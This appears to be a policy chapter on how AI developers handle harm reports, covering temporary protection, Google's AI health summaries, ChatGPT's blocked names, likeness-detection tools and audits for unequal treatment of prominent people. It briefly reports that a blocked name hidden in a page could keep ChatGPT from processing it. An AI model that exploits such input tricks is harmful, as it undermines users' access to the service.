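| 3 hours | 71% | 99% |
| 12 hours | 25% | 95% |
| 48 hours | 0.4% | 82% |

These half-lives are invented, and a repost can start the spread again. But in the fast case, a platform that used its full 48 hours would prevent almost none of the first burst of views. Staff cannot always finish an investigation in an hour, so the victim may need *temporary protection*, a reversible measure that lasts until the report has been checked. The Oversight Board similarly told Meta to hide severe content during review.

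An AI developer can block one output, for example by refusing requests to edit a particular photograph. It can pause a feature, such as image editing, for everyone. If it also runs a social network, it can hide a post there. Each measure can harm people who have done nothing wrong, so the developer has to compare that harm with the harm of waiting.

Waiting is usually worse than acting immediately when the harm is spreading or hard to undo and the company can easily restore what it has blocked. An intimate image meets both conditions, so even a fairly weak report can justify hiding one for a day. The same reasoning applies when a chatbot appears to be recommending lethal doses of a medicine, since the developer can replace the answer with a link to a poison control centre until a doctor has checked the dose.

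Wrongful blocking can be worse when the content loses its value within hours, or when many people depend on it. Suppose a genuine video shows a candidate taking a bribe, and his campaign reports it as an AI fake two days before the election. Hiding it for 48 hours would keep voters from seeing it before election day. Prominent people have more reason than most to misuse temporary protection, because there is more true information about them that the public needs. When material about public affairs is disputed, the company can leave it up with a notice that its authenticity is in question, and hide it only when there is a direct threat to someone's safety.

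Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the American law "a weapon of mass censorship", but accepts that intimate image abuse is a serious harm. The Act's text partly supports her worry. It protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, and doesn't set out a way for the poster to object. The criminal part of the Act exempts images that are a matter of public concern, but the removal rule doesn't include that exemption.

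The penalties also favor deletion. Suppose wrongly deleting a legitimate post costs a platform $5 in lost goodwill, and ignoring a valid request costs the full $53,088. A platform that cared only about money would delete the post if the chance that the request was valid exceeded about 1 in 10,000. Regulators won't catch and fine every failure, so the real incentive is weaker. But a company that wants to be fair to both sides can't rely on the penalties to balance their interests, so it should tell the person whose content it has hidden and let that person reply.

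Before pausing a whole feature, a developer should compare the abuse a pause would stop with the legitimate use it would block. Imagine an image editor that receives a million requests a day, 2,000 of them to undress real people. A one-day pause stops 2,000 abusive pictures and turns away 998,000 legitimate requests, or 499 for each abusive one. Most people would probably accept making 499 users wait a day to edit their holiday photographs to spare one woman. If only one request in a million were abusive, the case for a pause would be far weaker, and the developer should look for a narrower block. The developer should also consider who relies on the feature. People in a crisis may have nobody to talk to except a chatbot, and switching it off could hurt some of them.

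Temporary measures tend to become permanent when nobody is responsible for ending them. A developer can prevent this by giving each measure an expiry date and a named reviewer who must lift, extend or replace it. If the reviewer misses the date, an apparent intimate image should stay hidden while a manager takes over the case, but the developer should normally restore other disputed content. The same conditions should trigger temporary protection for everyone. If a company blocks requests about the actor's photograph while it investigates, it should also block requests about the nurse's.

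### Google's health summaries

Most removal laws require a platform to delete a picture and its copies, but not to change the model that made it. Britain has gone further by making it a crime to supply "nudification" tools, according to Osborne Clarke, but it is less clear how the ban would apply to a general-purpose image generator with weak safeguards. For most faults, developers choose whether to fix only the reported case or the general problem.

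On 2 January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of health advice in Google's AI Overviews. When people asked about the normal range for liver blood tests, the summaries listed numbers with little context and made no allowance for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Someone with serious liver disease could have concluded that their results were normal and skipped a follow-up appointment.

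On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the summaries for two questions, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Slightly different searches still produced them, such as "lft reference range", where "lft" stands for liver function test. When the technology site TechCrunch tried these searches later that day, the summaries no longer appeared.

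Google told the Guardian that it did not comment on individual removals. It said that when summaries lack context, "we work to make broad improvements", and that it also acts under its policies where appropriate. It also said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that the information was in many cases not inaccurate. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, welcomed the removals but worried that Google could switch off one search result at a time without dealing with the wider problem of AI health advice. Other summaries the Guardian had criticised, including some about cancer and mental health, stayed in place.

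The change later that day has two plausible explanations. Google may have been introducing a broader fix that had not yet reached every search, or someone may have read the article and added the published variants to a list. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to try wordings that nobody has published, because either action would remove the summaries for the searches in the newspaper.

A developer testing its own fix should do the same, with more than a handful of wordings. If a fix misses one wording in ten, staff who test five new wordings have a 59% chance of seeing no failure (0.9⁵). If they test 30, the chance falls to 4%. The variants should include misspellings, abbreviations, other languages and the vague questions that frightened people ask, since a patient is less likely than a journalist to use the exact phrase already reported.

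### ChatGPT's filters on names

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to print the name David Mayer. They soon found other names that triggered the same error. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whose lawyers had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT described him as a criminal convicted in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment in 2023, citing a newspaper article that did not exist. Other names included Jonathan Zittrain, also a law professor, and Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority.

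OpenAI unblocked David Mayer's name within days, saying that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". It did not publish a list of blocked names or explain how a person could have their name added or removed. Hood's and Turley's complaints very probably led to the filters on their names, but Mayer's case shows that a filter does not prove that anybody complained.

The filter worked for Hood because ChatGPT could hardly repeat a false story about him without printing his name. But it didn't protect other people the model might falsely accuse, since OpenAI had blocked his name without fixing the model's tendency to invent crimes. It was also less useful for someone who wanted a correction than for someone who wanted ChatGPT to stop mentioning them, because users who asked about Hood could no longer learn that he had been a whistleblower.

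The filter also affected other people with the same names. A plumber called Jonathan Turley could not have used ChatGPT to write his CV, and a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used it to sort the class register. Ars Technica, a technology news site, reported that a blocked name in a web page or document could stop ChatGPT from processing it. Anyone could therefore keep ChatGPT away from a page by hiding such a name in the text. The little-known people who shared a blocked name had not asked for the filter, and most would not have known why ChatGPT kept failing.

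A better fix would target accusations instead of names. The developer could have its model check for a reliable source before stating that any living person has committed a crime, and decline if it finds none. This would protect Hood, his namesakes and people who have never heard of the problem. However, the model would sometimes refuse to repeat a true accusation that is poorly documented online, and some of those refusals would benefit powerful people. The Gemma case suggests that such a fix is feasible, since Google's main model did not invent the accusation that Gemma had made against Senator Blackburn.

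A name filter can still be reasonable for a few days while engineers work on a better fix. If the filter will stay in place longer, the developer should let people who share the name report problems and should block only the false claim where possible.

### Tools that protect a person's likeness

Newer tools protect a person's face instead of a name, and famous people got access to several of them first. In December 2024 YouTube announced that clients of Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, would test its system for finding AI-generated copies of people's faces. In 2025 it added some of its most popular creators, and that October it began opening the system to members of its Partner Programme, who earn money from their videos. In March 2026 it started a pilot for government officials, political candidates and journalists.

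To enrol in the version for creators, a person gave YouTube a government identity document and a short video of their face. The software then searched new uploads for that face, and the person could review the matches and ask for removal. Over 15 months, access widened from an agency's clients to a large number of working creators, but each stage selected people by audience, earnings or public role. In October 2025 the nurse could not have joined without a successful channel.

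Meta began with famous people for a different reason. Fraudsters use famous faces in scam advertisements because strangers trust them, so the most prominent people were the most likely targets. In late 2024 Meta expanded a test of facial recognition against these advertisements, enrolling tens of thousands of public figures and allowing them to opt out, and in 2025 it brought the system to Britain and the EU. This also benefited the people whom the advertisements would have cheated. There was also a practical argument for starting with a small group, as YouTube did. It helps engineers find errors, such as software that flags a creator's own videos as fakes, before millions of people depend on the tool.

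Those reasons justify limiting a pilot to famous people, but they don't justify making that limit permanent. Fame is a poor guide to who needs protection from sexual deepfakes, as the cases of schoolgirls in Almendralejo and Westfield show. A developer that starts with famous people should publish a date by which others can enrol and say what has to happen before then. Enrolment also requires users to hand over a face scan and an identity document, and a woman who has just discovered that someone misused her photographs may not want to give a company more images of herself.

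Other designs don't require anyone to enrol before the abuse happens. Sora 2's consent rule was meant to protect living people even if they had taken no action. Any adult can submit a fingerprint of an image to StopNCII.org. In Britain, Ofcom's codes have recommended since 30 September 2026 that some services use the same matching technology to detect intimate images, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Ministers can also set up a national register of such images, and the UK government wants victims to need to report a picture only once.

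### When a prominent complaint helps everyone

The best argument for handling a famous person's complaint first is that it may lead to a general fix. Suppose dealing with the actor's report immediately makes 50 other people wait two hours longer, a total of 100 hours. If the company repairs its image model five days sooner as a result, and 200 other people would have been exposed to abuse throughout that time, the repair prevents 24,000 hours of exposure. If an hour of waiting is as bad as an hour of exposure, putting the actor first is worthwhile when the chance of that result is more than one in 240.

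The argument fails if the company can satisfy the actor with a fix that protects only her, such as blocking her name. The other 200 people may even be worse off, because the person with the best chance of forcing a repair no longer has a reason to complain. Easy fixes for well-known individuals can therefore reduce the pressure on the company to make its product safe.

The argument also does not depend on the actor's fame, because the 24,000 hours come from the repair, and a report from the nurse about the same fault could justify the same repair. If staff would have made the repair only for the actor, they are not treating the nurse's reports properly. The argument therefore supports giving priority to any report that could lead to a general fix, and holding the company to that fix once a prominent person has received early attention.

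Single fixes are sometimes appropriate. A chatbot's mistake about one singer's birthplace may have no wider cause that engineers can find. Sometimes a general fix would block too much, as when a model refuses every question about liver tests because some of its answers were misleading. Often both are needed, with a single fix today for the person being harmed and a general one when it is ready. Staff should then keep the case open until the general fix is in place, so that it is not forgotten.

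### A procedure for choosing the fix

A developer can build these points into the way it closes a report. For the nurse's picture, the steps would be:

1. **Reproduce the fault.** Staff try to make the model undress a fictional person in an ordinary photograph, unless they already did this when checking the report.
2. **Test variants and other names.** They change the wording, the language and the type of photograph. They compare well-known names with invented ones, in case an existing filter protects only celebrities. A fault that appears across many variants calls for a general fix.
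3. **Find earlier reports of the same fault.** They search open and closed reports by what the model did, because other victims will have described it in different words. They also note the date of the first one, which shows how long the company has had the information.
4. **Apply the fix to those reports.** If the actor's picture went into a matching bank, the pictures in the earlier reports go in too, after the same two reviewers have checked them. Staff then repeat the tests with wordings they have not used before.
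5. **Tell the people who sent them.** Each gets a short message about what has changed and what the company cannot undo, such as copies on other people's phones. The subject line should reveal nothing, because an abusive partner may be reading the victim's email.
6. **Record why a single fix was chosen.** The note names the person who decided, estimates what a general fix would cost and how many people it would protect, and sets a date to look again.

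Busy teams are most likely to skip the third step, because everyone pressing for an answer already has one. It is also the step where an unknown person gains most from a famous person's complaint. If the nurse reported the fault in March and the actor reported it in June, staff should reopen the nurse's case when they search in June, even if they closed it months earlier for lack of proof.

Acceptable reasons for the sixth step include a fault with no wider cause, a general fix that would block too much legitimate use, and a repair that is not ready yet. "The complainant is satisfied" should not count as a reason, because it doesn't show whether people who haven't complained are still affected.

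## Auditing for unequal protection

A developer can have fair rules for receiving, ranking and fixing reports and still help prominent people sooner, because staff may not apply the rules evenly. Detecting this requires comparing what happened to similar reports from different people. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI harm reports, but researchers have made similar ones for airlines, financial firms and social media.

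### Airlines and customers with many followers

The best evidence on prominence comes from customer service. *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2018) examined 173,662 complaints that customers tweeted to seven major US airlines between September 2014 and May 2015. The airlines answered 46% of them. Customers with more followers were more likely to get an answer and tended to get it sooner.

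Gunarathne and colleagues report that the odds of a reply rise by 5.5% each time a customer's follower count is multiplied by about 2.7 (one unit on the natural log scale). They calculated this by treating a coefficient from a probit model as if it came from a logistic model. Their own check with a logistic model implies about 9%. At that rate, a customer with a 46% chance of a reply would have a 61% chance with a thousand times as many followers. Extra followers shortened the wait only for customers who already had more than about 600, roughly the top quarter.

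The researchers could read almost everything the airlines' employees saw, so they could allow for differences between the complaints. They sorted the tweets into 40 groups by content and style, and accounted for how busy each airline was. Customers with many followers complained about much the same things as everyone else. But the researchers couldn't see how much each customer spent. If frequent flyers also have more followers, the effect of having many followers may be larger or smaller than it looks.

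The researchers also surveyed 559 customers who had received at least two replies, and only 11% thought the airline's social media team had solved their problem. A companion study of one airline, *What Drives Successful Complaint Resolutions on Social Media?* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2017), found that complainants with more followers were more likely to be satisfied with the exchange, so their advantage may go beyond getting a reply.

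An AI developer might show less favouritism than the airlines did, because a harm report sent through a form is private, whereas a customer's followers could see an airline ignore a public complaint. But it might also show more, because an actor's lawyer will make sure the developer knows who the client is, and the airlines knew little about most complainants beyond their profiles.

### Income, race and language

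People can also get worse treatment because of their income, race, country or language, even if nobody famous is involved. An auditor should measure these differences separately from prominence. For example, if most well-known people who complain write in English, a team that handles English reports faster will seem to favour well-known people. The auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing well-known and unknown people who write in the same language.

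*The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (Haendler and Heimer, 2021) covers complaints about financial firms sent to a US federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, between January 2014 and March 2020. Firms returned money in 4.21% of cases from the poorest fifth of areas and 6.26% from the richest fifth. The figures were 3.95% in the areas with the largest share of Black residents and 5.92% in those with the smallest. Rich and poor areas filed about the same share of complaints. The database gives only a complainant's postal code, so these results describe neighbourhoods, not individuals.

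In 2021 Haendler and Heimer found no large differences in how well people from richer and poorer areas wrote or how often they mentioned refunds. The gap in refunds between these areas was small under the Obama administration and grew under Trump's. They suggested that firms expected a more lenient regulator and became less accommodating, especially to customers who brought in less revenue. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (Haendler and Heimer, 2025) used confidential records of nearly two million complaints and reached a different explanation. Better-off people more often asked for a refund, alleged fraud and attached documents, and differences between firms explained little. An outside auditor with only public data may therefore measure a gap correctly and still misjudge its cause.

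The later paper also found that restitution rose when the regulator reviewed companies' responses to complaints, but better-off people gained the most. An AI developer could get the same result if an audit makes its staff more generous to people who ask for a specific remedy. Staff should offer the remedy to people who don't know what to ask for, and auditors should measure the gap again afterwards.

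Differences in how often platforms remove people's posts are harder to interpret. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 American social media users about removals they disagreed with. In the previous year, 46% of transgender respondents had content removed, compared with 26% of cisgender respondents. Platforms had removed the accounts of 16% of Black respondents and 10% of white respondents. They had also removed the accounts of 21% of conservatives and 10% of moderates.

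The researchers then analysed detailed answers from 207 people in the affected groups. Conservatives more often described posts that seemed to break the rules, such as misinformation or hate speech. Transgender users more often described posts that seemed to follow the rules but that a platform had removed as adult content. Similar gaps can thus have different causes. But the researchers had only the users' descriptions of the posts. The researchers also disclosed that they were all politically liberal, which could have affected their judgement in borderline cases.

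Reading individual cases can also make a gap look less suspicious. Reddit moderators were more likely to remove content from throwaway accounts, which are created for temporary use, than from identified ones. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) checked examples against the rules and concluded that moderators treated both kinds of account the same. But the study had only 48 removed items from throwaway accounts, which is too few to rule out a modest bias.

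Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on language in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, though part of it is simulated. They had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and found that about 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later. Hateful tweets were no more likely to have disappeared if they were violent or had attracted more engagement. Removal did not detectably depend on language either, but hateful tweets were so rare that the tests could detect only large differences.

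Tonneau and colleagues then estimated how much Twitter's reported number of moderators could reduce users' exposure to hate speech if they started with the posts most likely to be hateful and most widely seen. English, French and German speakers would see noticeably less hate speech, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese speakers would get almost no protection. The estimate does not describe what Twitter did. An AI developer could make a similar estimate by comparing the number of serious reports per qualified reviewer across languages.

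A chatbot that takes complaints could further disadvantage people whose reports it interprets less accurately. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes how outsiders can test whether a chatbot serves speakers of particular dialects less well. To apply such a test to a complaints chatbot, an auditor could submit the same account of harm in several dialects and compare the summaries that reach staff.

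### Meta's trusted partners

Meta's trusted partners are organisations that report dangerous content through a special channel. *Safety at Stake* (2023) reports that even with this privileged access, they got very unequal service. Its publisher, Internews, a nonprofit that supports independent media and is itself a partner, gathered the experiences of 24 of the 465 partners. Meta took between a day and eight months to answer, and sometimes never answered.

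Ukraine was the exception, with partners there usually hearing back within 24 to 72 hours, while partners in Ethiopia waited weeks or months over similar reports about the war in Tigray. The Ukrainian partners had not received such quick answers before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, so it is less likely that their reports were better written or easier to assess. Meta said it considered known violence and upcoming elections when setting priorities, but both countries were at war. The most likely explanation is that Meta assigned more staff to the war that was getting more attention, although Internews had no internal records to prove it.

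Outside Ukraine, the partners who could message someone at Meta on WhatsApp or Signal got the best results. One partner's results got much better when a more responsive employee took over responsibility for its country. It's unclear whether these messages received case numbers or counted in Meta's statistics. If they did not, an audit of the official channel would miss some of the fastest cases and underestimate the advantage of knowing someone at Meta.

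Meta replied that the small sample did not give a full or accurate picture. Internews could approach only organisations it already knew, because Meta keeps its list of partners confidential and declined to tell the partners about the review. Internews's evidence shows that long, unexplained delays happened in several countries, but not how common they were.

### Comparing reports of similar severity

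Prominent people's reports may be more severe on average. They may receive more threats, and their staff may deal with trivial problems without contacting the developer. Some of the difference in how quickly reports are handled would then be justified.

Imagine that an auditor examines 1,000 reports and counts how many the developer resolved within 24 hours. All the figures are invented.

| Reports | Prominent people | Everyone else |
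|---|---|---|
| Severe | 36 of 40 (90%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Mild | 5 of 10 (50%) | 158 of 790 (20%) |
| All | 41 of 50 (82%) | 238 of 950 (25%) |

The raw gap is 57 percentage points, but 80% of the prominent people's reports are severe, compared with 17% of the others. To remove this difference, the auditor can calculate what each group's rate would be if it had the same mix as all 1,000 reports, of which 20% are severe and 80% mild:

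prominent people: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

everyone else: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%

Adjusting for severity reduces the gap from 57 points to 32. A newspaper that published the raw figures would therefore greatly exaggerate the favouritism, but a company would also be wrong to attribute the whole gap to severity.

The 58% adjusted rate is very uncertain because most of it depends on ten mild reports. If the developer had resolved four of them instead of five, the adjusted rate would be 50%. A result of 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Even if every other number in the table were exact, the adjusted gap could be anywhere from 7 to 57 points.

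The comparison of severe reports is firmer. The plausible range for the resolution rate is about 76% to 97% for the prominent people and 42% to 58% for everyone else. The auditor can also apply everyone else's rates to the prominent people's 50 reports. At those rates, the developer would have resolved 22 (half of the 40 severe reports plus a fifth of the 10 mild ones), but it resolved 41. This gap of 19 reports, or 38 percentage points, depends far less on the ten mild cases.

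Both calculations are legitimate, but they give different gaps, so the auditor should choose one before seeing the results. Publishing the rates for each severity level lets readers calculate the gap themselves.

### Severity ratings influenced by fame

Adjusting for severity works only if staff rated severity fairly. Suppose 20 of the prominent people's 40 "severe" reports were really mild, and staff overrated them because they recognised the names. The developer resolved 18 of those 20 within a day. Correcting the ratings changes the adjusted rates to 79% for prominent people and 25% for everyone else, which widens the gap from 32 points to 54. The biased ratings had made much of the favouritism look like a proper response to severity.

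An auditor can check for this by giving a sample of closed reports to new raters who don't see names, occupations, follower counts or the original ratings. For example, staff might have given prominent people's reports an average severity of 60 out of 100, while the new raters give them 48. For everyone else's reports, the staff average might be 41 and the new raters' 40. Staff ratings would then be 12 points higher than the new ratings for prominent people, but only one point higher for everyone else.

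The new raters still need to know about harm that fame causes. A summary can leave out the victim's name and still mention that a video reached a million people or that strangers have published the victim's address. Raters will sometimes guess who the victim is, so they should mark those cases, and the auditor should check whether the results change when those cases are excluded. Someone outside the triage team should write the summaries, because a team member who thinks a case is important may describe it more vividly.

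### Matched test reports

A more direct test is to create two reports that describe the same harm with the same evidence and differ only in how prominent the sender appears. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) applies this approach to a language model that grades call-centre workers. It tests whether the grade changes when details that should not matter are changed, for example by replacing the name John with Sathya or altering the customer's profile.

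The safest way to use this method is to replay old cases. An auditor takes a closed report, writes one version from an unknown teacher and another from a well-known actor, and gives them to different members of staff to rate. This delays real reports only by the time staff spend on the exercise. But staff who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, and a replay can't show whether a lawyer's phone call would have moved the case up the queue.

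Sending test reports through the real channels would show whether a victim's fame affects how a report is handled. The CCDH's test of OpenAI and the X study by Li and colleagues both sent test material to companies, but neither varied the victim's fame. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) used bots to send messages through the moderation software of the streaming site Twitch, which flagged only 22% of hateful content at its strictest setting. Software can check thousands of messages without making anyone wait, but fake reports to human reviewers take time from real victims.

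Suppose an auditor sends 100 pairs of reports. The developer treats both versions alike in 58 pairs, helps only the prominent person within a day in 30, and helps only the unknown person within a day in 12. If fame made no difference, the 42 unequal pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100 tests. At 15 minutes per report, the test would take about 50 hours of staff time. That could be reasonable for a large developer if the test leads to fairer treatment of thousands of people, but not for a team of three with a backlog of suicide reports.

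Test reports also deceive employees, and can do other harm if the auditor is careless. An internal auditor should follow several rules:

- Tell staff in advance that tests will take place during the year, but not when.
- Use fictional people, and never create sexual images of a real person or false accusations against one.
- Avoid emergencies, because a fake suicide warning could send staff or police after someone who does not exist.
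- Stop sending tests when the team has an unusual backlog, and withdraw each one once staff have decided what to do.
- Use the results to correct the process, not to punish individual reviewers.

Reviewers can look up an invented actor and find nothing. The auditor may therefore have to test other signs of influence, such as a letter from a law firm or a claim to have a large audience, with the cooperation of the firm or person involved. The two versions of the report should go to different reviewers, in random order and on different days. Otherwise a reviewer may notice the duplicate and close it.

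Outside researchers usually can't warn staff or withdraw a report from the queue, so they have stronger reasons to send only a few tests and explain them to the company afterwards. They should also avoid forms that require a sworn statement, since a false one may be illegal. But if every test needs the company's approval, the least cooperative companies will never be tested. Twitter acknowledged in a 2015 customer service guide that outsiders could open accounts under any name and work out a company's priorities from its replies. Gunarathne and colleagues quote the guide's advice: "If these criteria became public, would they embarrass you?"

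### Missing reports, empty closures and long waits

Even a perfect comparison of reports leaves out victims who never sent one. In the invented example, staff quickly resolved 80 of the 160 severe reports from people who were not prominent. If another 160 such victims never reported, staff quickly helped only 25% of all such victims, not 50%. To estimate how many reports are missing, the auditor can use repeat reports of the same harm, as Liu and colleagues did, or, for private chats, surveys and random samples.

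Another mistake is to count a closed case as a solved one. Firms closed 80% of the complaints in Haendler and Heimer's first study with only an explanation, and paid money in about 5%. An auditor who counted closures would have missed almost all of the difference between rich and poor areas. An AI developer should record the remedy separately, such as blocking an image, correcting an answer or changing the model. An auditor can then read a sample of closed cases and, a few weeks later, ask the people who reported them whether the harm has stopped.

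A quick refusal can look like good service in response-time statistics. One of Meta's trusted partners told Internews about posts that falsely accused a man of belonging to ISIS. Meta answered that the posts did not break its rules, and removed them only after the partner sent a news article about the man's murder. Internews does not establish that the posts led to his death, but a table of response times would record Meta's first answer as a resolved case.

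A median response time can hide very long waits. In *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025), Meta gives the median time to a final response as 1.02 days for the second quarter of 2022. On 21 June 2022, Internews sent Meta a report about incitement to violence against LGBT people and waited 232 days for an answer. Both figures can be correct, because lengthening the waits above the median does not change it.

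Meta's other figures are more informative. It resolved 69% of cases within five days in the second quarter of 2022 and 81% two years later, so the slower share fell from 31% to 19%. But partners reported about four times as many posts and accounts in the later quarter. If the number of cases grew at the same rate, about two and a half times as many cases took longer than five days. Meta also groups countries by continent, so long delays in Ethiopia might not be visible in a good average for Africa.

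Leaving out unfinished cases can distort a median even more. Suppose a developer receives 100 reports, resolves 60 within a day and ignores 40. The median for resolved reports is less than a day, however long the other 40 people wait. A better measure is the share of all reports, including unanswered ones, that led to a remedy within one, seven and 30 days.

### What to publish

A developer could publish the following figures every six months, separately for prominent people and everyone else and, where the numbers are large enough, by language and country:

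- **Time to first human review, by severity.** The developer should count from when the report arrived and give the median, the time within which it reviewed 95% of reports, and the number still waiting.
- **Time to remedy, by severity.** A temporary block and a lasting fix should be separate entries, and an automatic reply should count as neither.
- **Share closed without human review.** The total should include reports that software closed because nobody reached them in time.
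- **Reversals on appeal.** These need the number of closed cases and the number of appeals beside them, because a low reversal rate means little if hardly anyone knows how to appeal.
- **Queue jumps.** The developer should give their number, the staff hours they took and the reasons, such as a danger to life, a new fact or a request from an executive.
- **Share of general fixes.** Of the faults that staff confirmed, this is the share that the developer fixed for everyone.

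None of these figures is useful without a definition of prominence. The developer could count people as prominent if they held national office or had more than 100,000 followers on the day before the incident. The date matters because the harm itself can make someone well known. If a fake picture of the nurse went viral, her case would be salient, but she should still count as not prominent. A separate team can add this label after the case closes, so that the staff who rank reports never see it.

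Language and country are easier to label than race or income, because staff usually know them already. Race and income are also more sensitive, and most people would not expect to disclose them to report a fake picture. For these, an auditor can use anonymous surveys or area statistics, as Haendler and Heimer did, and accept less precise results.

### Who can check the figures, and what can stay secret

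The people who run triage should not be the only ones who audit it. An internal team can do much of the auditing if it reports to the board and not to the managers it is checking. It has access to every case, but its members still depend on the company for their pay and promotion. An outside auditor could examine a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish a conclusion without publishing the cases. The auditor must choose the sample, because the company could otherwise pick the cases it handled best.

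A regulator could go further by demanding records and penalising false figures. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 concern catastrophic risks, so they are unlikely to examine how long the nurse waited. Academics and campaigners can send test reports and publish what they find, but they usually can't see why staff made a decision. They can also lose access to data. Tonneau and colleagues studied tweets from before Twitter changed owners because researchers could still collect public data on a large scale then.

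Companies have good reason to keep some information secret. Publishing the exact rules that software uses to detect false reports would help people write convincing ones, and details of a case can expose a victim. But companies can publish the number of severe reports that waited more than a week without revealing those rules or details. When Internews asked Meta for average response times, Meta said that data protection laws prevented it from sharing information about actions taken against other users. Internews replied that it had asked only for totals and averages. Meta later published such figures on the Oversight Board's recommendation, so privacy had not made publishing them impossible.

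If a developer reports that one prominent person in a small country complained about a sexual deepfake, readers may guess who it was. To protect people in small groups, the developer can combine figures for several countries or periods, or write "fewer than ten" instead of an exact number. The outside auditor should still see the full data, or the developer could avoid scrutiny by dividing its figures into groups too small to publish. A company may also lack the data, as Meta did when the Oversight Board asked how often listed users under cross-check avoided penalties.

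### Warning signs in the figures

Some published figures are implausible. According to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), X told the EU that it moderated content with no delay and, in 99% of its recent records, without automation. Most of these decisions concerned synthetic media, which is hard to find by hand at that scale. An AI developer's claim that its staff read every report immediately deserves the same doubt.

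Comparing two sets of records can expose less obvious errors. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the totals in eight large platforms' first reports in the EU's new standard format, covering the second half of 2025, with 630 million records of individual decisions in a public database. All eight platforms had problems with the format, timeliness, consistency or completeness of their data, and some had given contradictory information. A standard format makes such checks easier, but the figures can still be wrong. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

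Other problems appear only when several measures move in different directions. The table shows an invented developer's figures for severe reports over one year.

| Measure | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first human review | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Time within which staff reviewed 95% of the reports they read | 5 days | 19 days |
| Closed without human review | 8% | 27% |
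| Closures reversed on appeal | 12% | 30% |
| Queue jumps | 40 | 110 |
| Queue jumps with a recorded danger to someone | 36 | 45 |
| Confirmed faults that led to a general fix | 25% | 10% |

The company could truthfully say that its typical review is 40% faster, even though the slowest reports wait almost four times as long and more than a quarter never reach a person. The rise in reversals suggests that many of the new closures are wrong. Queue jumps without a recorded danger have grown from 4 to 65, so staff may be moving cases for the company's benefit. General fixes have fallen, possibly because staff now satisfy individual complainants and leave the fault in place.

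Each change could also have an innocent explanation. A wave of spam would increase automatic closures, and an easier appeal form might bring in more people with good cases. The second half of the year may have had more faults that engineers could not fix quickly. An auditor can use the figures to decide which cases to read first, starting here with the 65 unexplained queue jumps and a random sample of the reports that nobody reviewed.

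If a developer records no queue jumps in a year, that can also be a warning sign. Executives may have stopped forwarding messages from important people, but staff may instead have stopped recording queue jumps. To check, the auditor can ask for the messages that executives forwarded, find the matching reports and see how long each one waited.
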